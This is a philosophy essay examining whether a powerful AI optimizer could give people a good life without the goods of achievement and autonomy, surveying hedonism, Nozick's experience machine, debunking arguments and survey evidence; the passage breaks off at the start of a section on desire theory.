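# Are achievement and autonomy dispensable or overrated? Skeptical replies to the claim that an optimizer cannot give people a good life

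## What are self-authored goods, and why might an optimizer be unable to supply them?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Other people can supply much of what adds to it. A doctor can relieve pain, and a benefactor can pay the rent. But some goods seem to depend on the person's own doing. Nobody can learn the violin on another person's behalf, for example. A self-authored good is one that a person has only if it comes about through their own choice or effort, and the main examples are achievement and autonomy. An optimizer is a system, such as a very capable AI, that steers the world towards whatever scores highest on its objective. If achievement and autonomy are important parts of a good life, it seems that an optimizer put in charge of making people's lives go well could not supply them, however powerful it was. Skeptics of this objection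 reply that these goods matter less than it requires, or that they matter only for the satisfaction they bring.

A woman wants to build a small wooden sailing boat and expects to spend two winters of evenings on it in a shed. An optimizer could put a boat identical to the one she would have built in the shed overnight. It could leave her memory alone, so that she knows she did not build the boat, or it could give her the pride and apparent memories of two winters' work, so that she feels the satisfaction of having built it. Either way she has not built it, and better engineering could not change that, because who built the boat is a fact about its history. The dispute is over whether having built the boat herself would be worth anything to her beyond the boat and the satisfaction.

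### Achievement and autonomy

In *Achievement*, a summary of her 2015 book of the same name, the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a process that ends in a product, and that the process must be difficult and the person must carry it out competently. Without the last two conditions, an acorn growing into an oak would count as an achievement.

Difficulty explains why climbing Everest is an achievement and reaching the summit by helicopter is hardly one. What is difficult varies with the person. Tying shoelaces is easy for most people, but in Bradford's example it is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm. The product need not be valuable, since being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. The competence condition excludes someone who struggles towards a goal with a confused idea of what she is doing. Bradford rejects a stricter rule, that the process must be one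 that would reliably produce the result, because developing penicillin and winning a race against a strong field both involved luck, yet the people who did them still deserve credit.

The overnight boat fails on both conditions. Bradford's account also seems to imply that an optimizer could not solve the problem by giving the woman a master boatbuilder's skill in her sleep. Bradford points out that learning to drive is an achievement but ordinary driving afterwards is not. If the woman woke up with the skill, she might build the boat so easily that building it would be only a small achievement.

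People mostly try to avoid difficulty, so the claim that it is good for them needs explaining. Bradford draws on perfectionism, the view that people live well by exercising characteristically human capacities, and she counts the will among these. Difficult work exercises the will, competent work exercises reason, and a valuable product makes the achievement more valuable. An optimizer could deliver only the product's value overnight, because a boat's seaworthiness doesn't depend on who built it.

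Autonomy is the directing of one's own life by one's own choices among acceptable options. The standard account comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". As Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets it out, Raz's account has three conditions:

- **Mental abilities.** The person can reason, plan and has some awareness of herself.
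- **Adequate options.** The choices open to her include large ones, such as a career, as well as small ones, and they are varied enough to exercise the capacities that people have a drive to use. They must not all turn on protecting the life she has.
- **Independence.** Nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Raz uses two characters to illustrate the demand for adequate options. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous. Life under an optimizer would presumably be nothing like the Hounded Woman's, but it could come to resemble a more comfortable version of the man's if the optimizer had already settled everything important.

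The demand for independence may be harder still for an optimizer to meet. Two people can face the same choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because somebody deliberately interfered. On Raz's view, as Burra reports it, such interference always invades autonomy, while natural conditions do not necessarily do so. An optimizer that arranges everybody's circumstances has many chances to interfere. It would not coerce or manipulate the woman by supplying her with timber and tools, but it would if it changed her desires until she wanted whatever was easiest to supply.

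Philosophers dispute parts of this account. Raz holds that autonomy has value only when a person uses it in pursuit of something good, and the chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this is too strong. Arvanitis (2017) objects that Raz relies on general, abstract principles rather than the psychology of the particular person. Even if both objections are right, autonomy still depends partly on how a life came to be the way it is, which makes it hard for an optimizer to supply.

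In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines a person who gets what she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it, but has no control over whether she gets it. The case, which adapts a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, comes close to describing a well-meaning optimizer. The person's life suits her, but she has not shaped it, and Wall takes this to show that a satisfying life can still fall short of a life on one's own terms. He acknowledges that he is assuming, without argument, that autonomy is part of wellbeing, so the case clarifies the position but gives a skeptic no independent reason to accept it.

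If Wall is right, freely choosing once to let the optimizer run everything would not make the rest of the woman's life autonomous. Wall separates a life that a person autonomously chose to enter from a life that she goes on directing. His example is John Stuart Mill's discussion of women who freely entered polygamous marriages and, in Mill's view, lost their freedom by doing so. Wall thinks that only continuing control captures what autonomy adds to wellbeing, because otherwise the later loss of control would not count as bad for the women at all.

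A person can have achievement or autonomy without the other. A prisoner whose guards force her to build a boat may achieve something without directing her own life. The woman in the shed who accepts the overnight boat, though she is free to refuse it, directs her life but achieves nothing. An optimizer could therefore damage one of these goods without damaging the other, and a reply that works for one may not work for the other.

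### Good in itself and good as a means

The objection depends on a distinction between what is good in itself and what is good only because of something else it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction through a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. The questions have to stop at something whose goodness does not come from anything else.

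Building the boat is good for the woman because she will have a boat to sail, get some exercise and enjoy her evenings. An optimizer could in principle provide each of these benefits without her building anything. If they are the only reasons building the boat is good for her, then it is good only as a means, and she loses nothing if the optimizer provides them instead. A defender of self-authored goods thinks that, in addition to these benefits, it is good for her simply to have built the boat.

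In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker tests whether something is good in itself by comparing two possible lives for one person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. He judges the life with more significant achievement to be better for the person. He argues that extra pleasure, friendship, knowledge or autonomy need not explain the difference, because achievement does not always bring more of these goods. People sometimes give up pleasure and friends for the sake of a goal, and some never learn that they succeeded. He reaches the same verdict about autonomy, which can lead to failures and missed pleasures as well as to successes.

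Hooker handles the rival explanation carefully, but his first step is a bare judgement about which life is better, and he gives readers who don't share it little reason to change their minds. The test also compares lives that are equal in everything else, so it can show that achievement counts for something, but not how much pleasure or friendship a person should give up to get it, and an optimizer offers that kind of trade.

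### Three theories of wellbeing

How much the missing fact matters depends on what wellbeing consists in. Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes his division as standard, though not free of problems.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it, and only pain makes it go badly. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years trying to find out how a child disappeared, and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. She had the same pleasures she would have had if she had been right, so hedonists hold that the failure did not in itself reduce her wellbeing. They should say the same about the woman who has the boat and a perfect feeling of having built it.

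According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired actually happens, even if the person feels nothing. Most desire theorists also count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Someone who wants snow only for a skiing trip gains nothing from the snow if she has had to cancel the trip. So whether the overnight boat is a success depends on whether the woman wanted to have a boat or to build one.

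Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not he or she wants or enjoys them. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The objection to an optimizer fits most naturally with this theory, because two of the five goods, achievement and autonomy, are self-authored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a common complaint that the theory seems élitist, since it implies that certain things benefit people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they bring pleasure or fulfil a desire.

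### Nozick's result machine

The idea that no machine could supply these goods goes back at least to *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine of the title gives a person any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. Nozick then imagines further machines, each designed to supply something the earlier ones lack. A transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. Because people would still want to make a difference to the world, he adds a result machine, which produces any result a person would have produced and contributes her share to any joint activity.

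A result machine made the boat that appears overnight. The boat is real and other people can sail in it, so the objection can't be that it is an illusion. Nozick still objected to such machines, and wrote that the most disturbing thing about all of them was "their living of our lives for us". He stressed that "live" is an active verb, and suggested that perhaps people want to live in contact with reality, which a machine cannot do for them.

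The passage is short and more tentative than its reputation suggests. Nozick asks in a parenthesis why people want to do things rather than merely experience doing them, and does not answer. Kraut (2024), summarising the passage, drops Nozick's "perhaps" and says that it is better for us to live our own lives, and that no machine can do that for us. Nozick himself was firmer later, in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he says that people want to alter reality and create new things themselves, and want their free choices to be actual choices. This comes close to naming achievement and autonomy. He adds that a connection with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important.

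People let others act for them all the time, so these remarks alone do not make a case against optimizers. A woman who buys bread has not let the baker live her life for her, and the same would be true if she bought her boat from a boatyard. The complaint applies only to a machine that takes over most of what a person would otherwise have done, or the parts that matter most to her.

### The objection, and where skeptics resist it

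With that restriction built in, the objection runs as follows:

1. Some goods, achievement and autonomy among them, exist in a person's life only if that person brings them about.
2. An optimizer that brings everything about removes these goods.
3. Their loss is large.
4. So a world that such an optimizer arranges is seriously deficient, however pleasant it is.

The opening premise combines two claims. The first is that nothing counts as the woman's achievement unless she did it, which is close to true by definition, and skeptics don't need to dispute it. The second is that having done it is good for her in itself, and much of the dispute is about this claim. The conclusion is also more modest than it may sound, because a world that is seriously deficient in one respect can still be better than the present one if the optimizer has also ended most disease and poverty.

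To separate the skeptical positions, we can write the value to the woman of building her boat as B + F + A, where B is what the boat is worth to her, F is the felt satisfaction and any other benefits that the work produces, and A is whatever the bare fact of having built it adds. Self-authored goods are dispensable if A is zero. They are overrated if A is above zero but is smaller than their defenders claim, or if other goods can make up for its loss. This assumes that the parts can be added together, which some defenders would not accept. Evidence about how people feel without work or struggle bears mainly on F and cannot settle by itself whether A is zero.

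Hedonists take the stronger position that achievement and autonomy are not good in themselves. On this view, the objection's first premise is false, and an optimizer that supplied the boat and all the pleasure would have left out nothing of value.

Desire theorists hold that the value of these goods to a person depends on whether she wants them. Heathwood observes that virtually everyone desires the usual entries on an objective list, which would explain why they look like goods for everybody. He argues that it is at least as plausible that a person with no interest in them gains nothing from them. A desire theorist can agree with the defender that the overnight boat fails the woman who wants to have built one, while counting it a complete success for a neighbour who only wants to go sailing. On this view, how much an optimizer would take away depends on what people want and whether it is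 free to change their desires.

Those who think self-authored goods are overrated can accept everything up to the claim that losing them is a large loss. They can find some support in Bradford, who defends the value of achievement at book length but says that difficulty is not the most important value and that obligations to other people often give stronger reasons. Washing clothes by hand in a basin would be difficult, and on her account an achievement, but she does not think people should give up their washing machines, partly because there are more valuable achievements to spend the time on. That reason would not apply to someone for whom an optimizer had already done those things too.

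The remaining reply is that an optimizer need not remove these goods. It could leave the shed alone, or provide timber and plans and then not interfere. Bradford notes that people bake bread and brew beer at home when better bread and beer are easy to get, and her two conditions can be met even when the product is available by other means. If the woman builds a boat when she could have an identical one on request, the boat is still difficult to build, and she still builds it competently. The reply works less well for achievements whose value lies largely in the product. A researcher who spends ten years finding a cure that an optimizer could have supplied in a night has done something difficult, but patients did not need her to do it. Work is ordinarily like this in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a solved world, where no practical task still requires human effort.

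## Is achievement good only because of how it feels?

If hedonists are right, an optimizer does not have to leave anyone real work to do, because A, the value to the woman of having built her boat, apart from how it feels, is zero. Most people find this hard to believe. They think it is better to have built a boat than only to believe you built one, and hedonists need to explain why they are wrong.

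The philosopher Roger Crisp has given one of the fullest explanations. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, compares three lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, takes her own major decisions and enjoys all of it. Q has spent her whole life on a machine that replays P's experiences to her, so her life feels exactly like P's, though she has done none of the things P did. R does everything that P does but takes no pleasure in it. Hedonists have to say that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp expects most readers to recoil from that. He tries to account for the reaction in a way that leaves hedonism standing:

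1. People usually enjoy their achievements.
2. People who aim at achievements get more pleasure than people who aim at pleasure.
3. Evolution and upbringing would have led people to prize achievement whether or not it was good in itself.
4. So people would be convinced that achievement matters in itself even if only the pleasure mattered, and their conviction is weak evidence that it does.

Crisp's blog post *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009) applies the same steps to personal achievement. It responds to a claim, made in a report for the British charity the Children's Society, that the aggressive pursuit of individual achievement was harming children. Crisp adds that the achievers may be harming themselves too, if they would be happier working less. He says that none of his points is a "knock-down argument", and each does have a weakness.

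### Do people value the achievement or the enjoyment?

Crisp observes that everything anti-hedonists put forward as good in itself involves experiences that people tend to enjoy. A novelist enjoys writing the novel and later enjoys looking back on having written it. Someone who thinks she values the achievement may really be responding to the pleasure.

Achievement may be good only because of how it feels, but the fact that achievement and pleasure usually occur together can't show this, because they could also occur together if both were good in themselves. We need cases of one without the other. Crisp imagines a writer, R, who writes her great novel out of duty or for the sake of the objective good and feels nothing. He asks whether her life is of any value to her, and doubts that she could care about her own wellbeing, since caring about something involves feelings about how it fares.

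Many people will agree with Crisp about R. But her case shows at most that achievement without pleasure is worth nothing to the achiever. The hedonist must also claim that pleasure alone is worth as much as pleasure with achievement. Someone who thinks achievement benefits only people who enjoy or want it (the hybrid view) can agree with Crisp about R and still think that P has a better life than Q.

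Crisp answers this when he discusses the appreciation of art. If appreciation can add value alongside enjoyment, he asks, why can't it add value on its own? But his own account of pleasure seems to fail the same test. In the 2003 paper he takes a pleasure to be an experience that a person wants, for the way it feels, while she is having it. It is good because it is an experience and because she wants it. Neither is enough alone, since an experience she doesn't want does her no good, and Crisp denies that wanting a friendship makes it part of her wellbeing, because a friendship isn't an experience. If two things can be valuable only in combination here, he needs some further reason to rule out the same for achievement and enjoyment.

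### The paradox of hedonism

The second step rests on what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who care only about their own pleasure tend to get less of it. The woman in the shed will enjoy her evening more if she is thinking about planks than if she keeps checking whether she is enjoying herself. John Stuart Mill, writing about his own depression, said, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Crisp concludes that achievement is good to aim at even if pleasure is the only thing worth having, much as a rule against lying can be a good rule even if only its consequences matter.

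Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, explains how a useful aim could come to seem valuable in itself. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who think that a desire gets stronger when acting on it brings happiness and fades when acting on it brings misery. For example, a person may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and, after years of enjoyment, want to do it for its own sake. They would then carry on for some time after the enjoyment stopped, though not forever.

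This is plausible as at least a partial psychological explanation. Silverstein admits that Brandt's stronger claim, that happiness is the source of all our desires, is controversial, and says he needs it only to be a large part of the truth. But the paradox is a weak reason for an optimizer to leave achievements to people, because it concerns what a person should aim at if she has to find her own pleasure. Other people can aim at her pleasure without her doing so, as parents do when they plan a child's birthday party, and an optimizer could too. Silverstein notes that Nozick's experience machine is an exception to the paradox, since a person who got into it thinking only of her own happiness would get what she wanted.

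Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, turns the paradox into an objection to hedonism. He starts from an explanation that Joseph Butler gave in 1726. Butler thought that pleasure comes from getting things we want, so that a person who wants nothing except pleasure has nothing to get pleasure from. If he was right, the paradox isn't a quirk of human psychology and would trouble any rational being. Dietz then argues as follows:

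1. A rational person does not want something for its own sake if she believes that it isn't worth wanting for its own sake.
2. So a rational person who believes that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake will want only pleasure.
3. Someone who wants only pleasure will get little of it.
4. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of what is worth wanting if rational people who believed it would, as a result, largely fail to get the thing in question.

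A perfectly rational hedonist, on this argument, could not care about a boat enough to enjoy building one.

The last premise is the easiest to doubt, because a belief can be both true and bad for the person who holds it. Dietz allows for this by adding "other things equal", so the premise decides only between theories that are otherwise about equally good. The argument also applies only to hedonists about wellbeing who think wellbeing is the only thing worth wanting, and it depends on Butler's view of pleasure. Crisp (2003) holds a view close to Butler's. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, rejects such views on the ground that people want pleasures because they feel good, so he can avoid Dietz's argument.

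Dietz also offers hedonists a reply. They can say that what is good for a person is whatever she takes pleasure in, and that it is good because she takes pleasure in it. A hedonist can then want to build a boat for its own sake, because building it is what is good for her. But this reply seems to concede ground to defenders of achievement. If building the boat is what is good for her, an optimizer that gives her only the memory of building it appears to leave that good out. Dietz does not discuss false memories, but he mentions that another philosopher, Daniel Pallies, is exploring whether a related idea would help hedonists with the experience machine. It would presumably help by committing them to the view that Q is missing something, which defenders of achievement already hold.

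### Does evolution explain the conviction away?

A debunking argument explains why people believe something without assuming the belief is true, and concludes that their belief is poor evidence for its truth. In Crisp's version, hunter-gatherers who achieved more would probably have received a larger share of the food, along with esteem and status, and children pick up their values from the people around them. So we would value achievement today even if it had never been good for anyone in itself.

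One objection is that pleasure can be debunked in the same way. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated being burned left more descendants, so we would prize pleasure and fear pain whatever their real value. Crisp replies that the value of pleasure seems less dependent on circumstances. He says some cultures appear to have lacked the individualism that goes with personal achievement, but all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain.

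I think this reply supports the opposite conclusion. We should expect natural selection to produce universal convictions, so the universal pursuit of pleasure makes an evolutionary explanation of it more convincing. If the value people put on achievement varies between cultures, evolution explains that value less well, and upbringing must explain more of it.

Hedonists have a better reply. A person with a toothache is aware of something bad while it lasts, wherever her capacity to feel it came from, so she doesn't have to rely on an inherited conviction that pain is bad. But a woman with perfect false memories can't tell from her own experience whether she built the boat. I think this difference gives pleasure an advantage over achievement, but it supports only the claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which nearly everyone who defends achievement already accepts. Hedonists also need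 the claim that nothing else is good for a person, and having a toothache provides no evidence for that.

In his 2009 post, Crisp is more cautious on this point than in his paper, writing that the evolutionary story "does not debunk" the claim that achievement is valuable, though it does give us reason to examine the claim more closely. Bramble, himself a hedonist, reports that he can set aside the usual biases and still feel that life on Nozick's machine would not be best for a person.

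Silverstein goes further. He argues that all our desires, including the desire for real achievements, trace back to happiness, and that the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. Railton, whose model Silverstein uses, favours a desire theory instead. Learning could also explain the pattern. If brains learn what to pursue through pleasure, a person's desires will trace back to pleasure whatever is in fact good for her.

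The bolder claim is also in tension with the first half of Silverstein's paper. There he imagines that tobacco companies have adulterated cigarettes so that almost everyone craves them for their own sake but nobody enjoys them. Smoking does these people no good, so he infers that even a nearly universal desire is unreliable evidence about wellbeing. If so, it is hard to see how he can treat the pattern of our desires as evidence for hedonism.

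An intuition is weaker evidence if we can explain well why people would have it whether or not it were true. The debunking argument therefore gives hedonists some help, but it does not reduce A to zero.

Crisp has three more arguments that don't depend on where our values came from. One is that how valuable an achievement seems depends on the perspective we take. *War and Peace* is a small thing compared with creating the universe, and if everybody were as clever as Einstein, physics at his level might not seem so valuable. This argument has some force when an optimizer can outdo everyone at everything. On Bradford's account, however, Jim's tying his shoelaces with one hand is no less of an achievement just because other people find it easy. Crisp believes that the choice of perspective matters less for enjoyment, but a pleasant afternoon is also a small thing compared with creating the universe.

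Crisp suggests that consequentialists should be wary of a good that depends on who did what, because they judge actions by their outcomes alone, regardless of who brings those outcomes about. I don't think they need to be. A consequentialist can count "she built a boat" as a good outcome without caring who arranges for more outcomes of that kind.

Crisp's last argument, about free will, is that if everything we do is determined by earlier causes, it isn't clear why Q should be less autonomous than P. But even if both lives were determined from the start, they would still differ, because P's decisions cause her novel to exist and nothing Q seems to decide causes anything of the kind.

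### False success and posthumous success

Hooker's amateur sleuth, who died wrongly believing that she had solved her case, is a harder problem for hedonists, who have to say that the mistake did not make her life any worse. Bramble defends this answer without appealing to evolution. He argues for what he calls the experience requirement, which is that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. If success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, he argues, it could benefit them after their deaths, and nothing can do that. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously famous after they died. If posthumous success benefited people, we should conclude that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, but we still think of their lives as sad.

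Bramble concedes that the argument isn't decisive, because posthumous success might benefit people slightly, but he asks for a principled reason why the benefit should always be slight. A defender of achievement can reply that the examples are about fame. Van Gogh painted the pictures while he was alive, and painting them may have been good for him even though so much else in his life was bad.

Bramble also asks why it should matter whether a person is still alive if her experiences don't matter. For achievement, a fairly simple answer is that achieving is something a person does, and the dead do nothing. This answer is incomplete for work that succeeds or fails after its author dies, such as a theory that other scientists later confirm. But the sleuth was already mistaken while she was alive, so denying that people can benefit after death does not settle her case.

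Bramble has a different reply to cases of deception during life. In a well-known example, a businessman is happy because he believes his family loves him, when they actually despise him. Bramble doubts that any family could keep up the pretence for years without it showing in their gestures and tone. The man would miss some of the pleasures of being loved even if he never suspected anything, so a hedonist can agree that he is worse off. This reply is ingenious and probably true of most families, but it doesn't apply to the sleuth, whose error about an old case need never affect how her days feel. Hedonists can only accept that the error did not matter to her wellbeing, and hope that the debunking argument makes this easier to believe.

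### The argument from the experience machine

Nozick's experience machine remains the standard argument against hedonism. Most people say they would refuse to spend their lives connected to it. Nozick took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel, and therefore that a good life requires more than feeling happy.

Silverstein accepts the first conclusion but denies that the second follows. He says the argument shifts between two meanings of "matters". The weather matters to someone who cares whether it rains, but that does not make the weather part of her wellbeing. People may also reject the machine because they find a life in a tank ugly, or unworthy of a human being, without thinking that it is bad for the person in the tank. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him. Silverstein doubts that anyone can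 separate these judgements so neatly.

He also thinks the case is too strange for our intuitions to be reliable. We learned to want contact with reality in a world where deception nearly always ends in suffering, and the machine breaks that connection. The same applies to the boat. In ordinary life, a woman who wrongly believes she can build boats will find out when one leaks, so she has reason to care whether she really has the skill. An optimizer that supplied sound boats and false memories would remove the penalty for being wrong.

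Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suspects a more specific error, status quo bias, which is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In one experiment he describes, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% took the chance to swap. To enter Nozick's machine, people would have to give up the only life they know. They may refuse because that life is familiar, and would perhaps cling to a machine just as hard if they had always lived in one.

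### Surveys on the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and to say whether they wanted to unplug. He told one group that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, looked for a version of the thought experiment with no status quo. His respondents, first-year philosophy and marketing students, read about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good. The students said which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and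 society. Other students answered Nozick's original question.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made him equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in a set of conference slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, again asked people about their own lives. Their family and friends stay in reality in one version and have all entered their own machines in the other.

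| Survey | The choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or go to prison in reality | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or be a rich artist in reality | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Nozick's original question | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, students | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
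| Weijers, online | Own life, family and friends in reality | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, online | Own life, family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

Surprisingly, half of De Brigard's students in the Monaco case turned down both wealth and reality to keep the life they had. His groups were small, though, and the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who unplugs in these stories loses everyone she knows. The students may have been attached to their friends rather than to the status quo. Rowland adds that De Brigard reversed the status quo bias rather than removing it, because he made the machine the familiar option.

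Between Nozick's question and the first Boris story, support for the machine rose by 38 points. The 2018 slides give the gap as 40 points, which is the sum of three rounded steps. Removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, accounts for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and removing the status quo for another 12. (Rowland gives the number of students who read about Boris as 82. A note in Weijers's paper has 77, which fits better, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 is.)

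By this estimate, status quo bias explains less than a third of the gap, although Weijers had earlier called it the best explanation of why people refuse the machine. It is also unclear whether choosing for a stranger makes people more accurate or only more casual. Weijers himself concludes only that his improved version gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

Rowland's main criticism is that Boris's life in the machine was so much more pleasant. A student who chose it for him might have thought that reality is good for people but that so much extra pleasure is better still. When Rowland made happiness equal, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or had assumed that the machine would be safer or more enjoyable. A consistent hedonist would have been indifferent, and the form had no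 box for that, but only one of the 73 said in their explanation that the choice made no difference.

I think this result is difficult for hedonists to explain. They can still say, with Silverstein, that people were judging which life is more admirable, though the question asked what was best for Boris. The result doesn't show how much reality is worth, since even a slight preference would decide a choice between otherwise equal lives. Together, the two Boris surveys suggest that most people place some value on reality and that about half would give it up for a much more pleasant life. If achievement is like reality in this respect, the view that achievement is overrated fits the surveys better than the view that it is dispensable.

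### Why the machine is a poor test of achievement

All of this concerns a machine that takes away a person's contact with reality, the company of other people, and the chance to do anything. An optimizer's gifts, such as the overnight boat, need not take away the first two. Someone could refuse the machine because of the illusion and the loneliness but have no objection to the boat.

Loneliness does seem to explain a good deal. In the 2018 surveys, support for the machine rose by 26 points when family and friends had entered machines too, even though respondents would have had no real contact with them in either case. Bramble thinks that many people would happily enter a shared machine with those they love. He offers a hedonist explanation, that a machine with nobody in it who really loves us might be unable to produce the full pleasures of love, which he counts among the greatest there are.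 A hedonist could therefore refuse such a machine too. He also imagines a machine that would give a person exactly the experiences she was going to have anyway, and he doesn't think plugging in to it would be worse for her, though he acknowledges that others may disagree.

The notes to Weijers's paper contain the nearest thing to a separate test of agency. In 2011 he had used a Boris story in which people on the machine really did make their own decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the later version people only felt as if they made decisions, and 54.5% of students chose it for him. If real choice were the main thing that people missed in the machine, we might expect removing it to make more difference. However, the gap is small enough to be chance, and the two groups answered in different years. The versions also differed by only a few words, which students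 could easily have skimmed, and even the real decisions had no effect outside the machine. The result is slight evidence that people care less about agency than philosophers suppose. A proper test would keep the boat and the friends real and vary only who did the work.

### Folk judgements of wellbeing

Surveys that don't involve an experience machine avoid some of these problems. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well life went for a painter called Richard. Different versions varied how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, or how successful he became, from world-famous to so obscure that he had to support himself by other means. The versions that varied his success repeatedly stated that he was happy, so that respondents would not assume that fame made him happier.

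All three factors affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. A second study, which set happiness against the other two, had similar results. Bronsteen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron on a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despise him. People's ratings of his life depended mainly on how he felt. In further experiments, Kneer and Haybron found that a person's actual circumstances had a "sizeable" effect, though it was much smaller than the effect of feelings.

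So ordinary people do not seem to be hedonists, but they give happiness more weight than most philosophers do. The painter study measures how much they value success, not achievement in Bradford's sense, because Richard paints his own pictures in every version and only their quality and reception change. A defender of self-authored goods is mainly interested in the value of having done the thing oneself.

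The results also do not settle what wellbeing is, as Bronsteen and colleagues say. They treat popular opinion as one kind of evidence among others. One of the four accepts Nozick's machine argument, two reject it and one is undecided.

### If the hedonist is right

Suppose hedonists are right anyway, and an optimizer acts on their theory. It could then replace building the boat with the feeling of having built it. But pride and some implanted memories would not be enough. The woman would have enjoyed two winters of evenings in the shed a great deal, and a memory of those evenings inserted overnight would not give her that pleasure. The optimizer would also have to give her as much pleasure as the evenings would have, though it could come from any source.

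A hedonist optimizer would let her build the boat herself only if that were the best source of pleasure. Bramble's version of hedonism makes this more likely than one might expect. He argues that absorbing pleasures, such as those of learning, are greater than they seem, because a person whose mind is on her work isn't attending to how much she enjoys it. He also holds that a pleasure exactly like one she has had before adds nothing in itself to how well her life goes. An optimizer that accepted this would have to keep finding her new pleasures instead of repeating the same glow of pride, and learning to build a boat is a good way to get some. Experiments can test whether people enjoy what they make more than what they receive.

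Crisp's version is less protective. He imagines a soul in heaven choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has mild, drowsy pleasures and can last as long as the soul likes. He thinks hedonists can prefer Haydn's life because nobody with our desires would trade Haydn's pleasures for any quantity of the oyster's. But an angel offers to change the soul's desires so that, as an oyster, it would want its simple sensations very strongly. Crisp accepts that the oyster's life would now be the better one. An optimizer that can alter what people want could do the same. If it made the woman want warm baths more intensely than she had ever wanted a boat, she would be better off on Crisp's theory.

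This would not make it right to treat her that way. Both men defend a theory of what is good for people, and Bramble says it does not follow that we may force pleasures on anyone. A hedonist can therefore condemn an optimizer that deceives the woman or tampers with her desires. But the hedonist would have to object that the optimizer wronged her, because on the hedonist's theory it did not make her life worse.

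## If wellbeing is getting what one wants, what can an optimizer not deliver?

Hedonists have to say that the woman who got her boat overnight, with implanted memories of building it, is no worse off than if she had built it herself. On the standard desire theory she is worse off, even if she never finds out, because she wanted to build a boat and didn't. Hooker's sleuth is in the same position, since she wanted to solve her case and died without solving it.

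By "satisfaction," desire theorists mean that things are as a person wants them to be, not that she has a certain feeling. So a skeptic can think that achievement is good only because people want it without thinking that it is good only for the feeling it brings. An optimizer that acted on the desire theory would have to make sure that the woman really built her boat.

### Desires about one's own doing

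Giving someone a boat cannot satisfy their desire to build one, and desires about running one's own life work the same way. A man who wants to choose where he lives does not get what he wants when an optimizer moves him to the town he would have chosen.

An optimizer can still help with desires like these. It can supply timber, plans and a patient teacher, which make the woman more likely to build her boat. How much help she can accept depends on exactly what she wants, because someone who wants to build a boat unaided can't accept a teacher. Desires to be needed are harder to satisfy. Suppose a ferryman wants islanders to depend on his boat. Once an optimizer could carry them across faster and more safely, it could satisfy him only by withholding the better service from everyone else.

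Some philosophers connect wellbeing with goals in particular. Heathwood lists "aim-achievement theories" separately from the desire theory. In *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (2004), Simon Keller argues that achieving a goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is foolish or immoral. People can want sunny weather without doing anything about it, but a goal is something they work towards. If achieving goals is what counts, the overnight boat does not benefit the woman in this respect, because her goal was to build one, and it does not benefit her neighbour either, because he only hoped one would turn up. Keller can still allow that the boat is good for both of them in other ways, since his claim is about only one respect in which a life goes better.

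### When believing is enough

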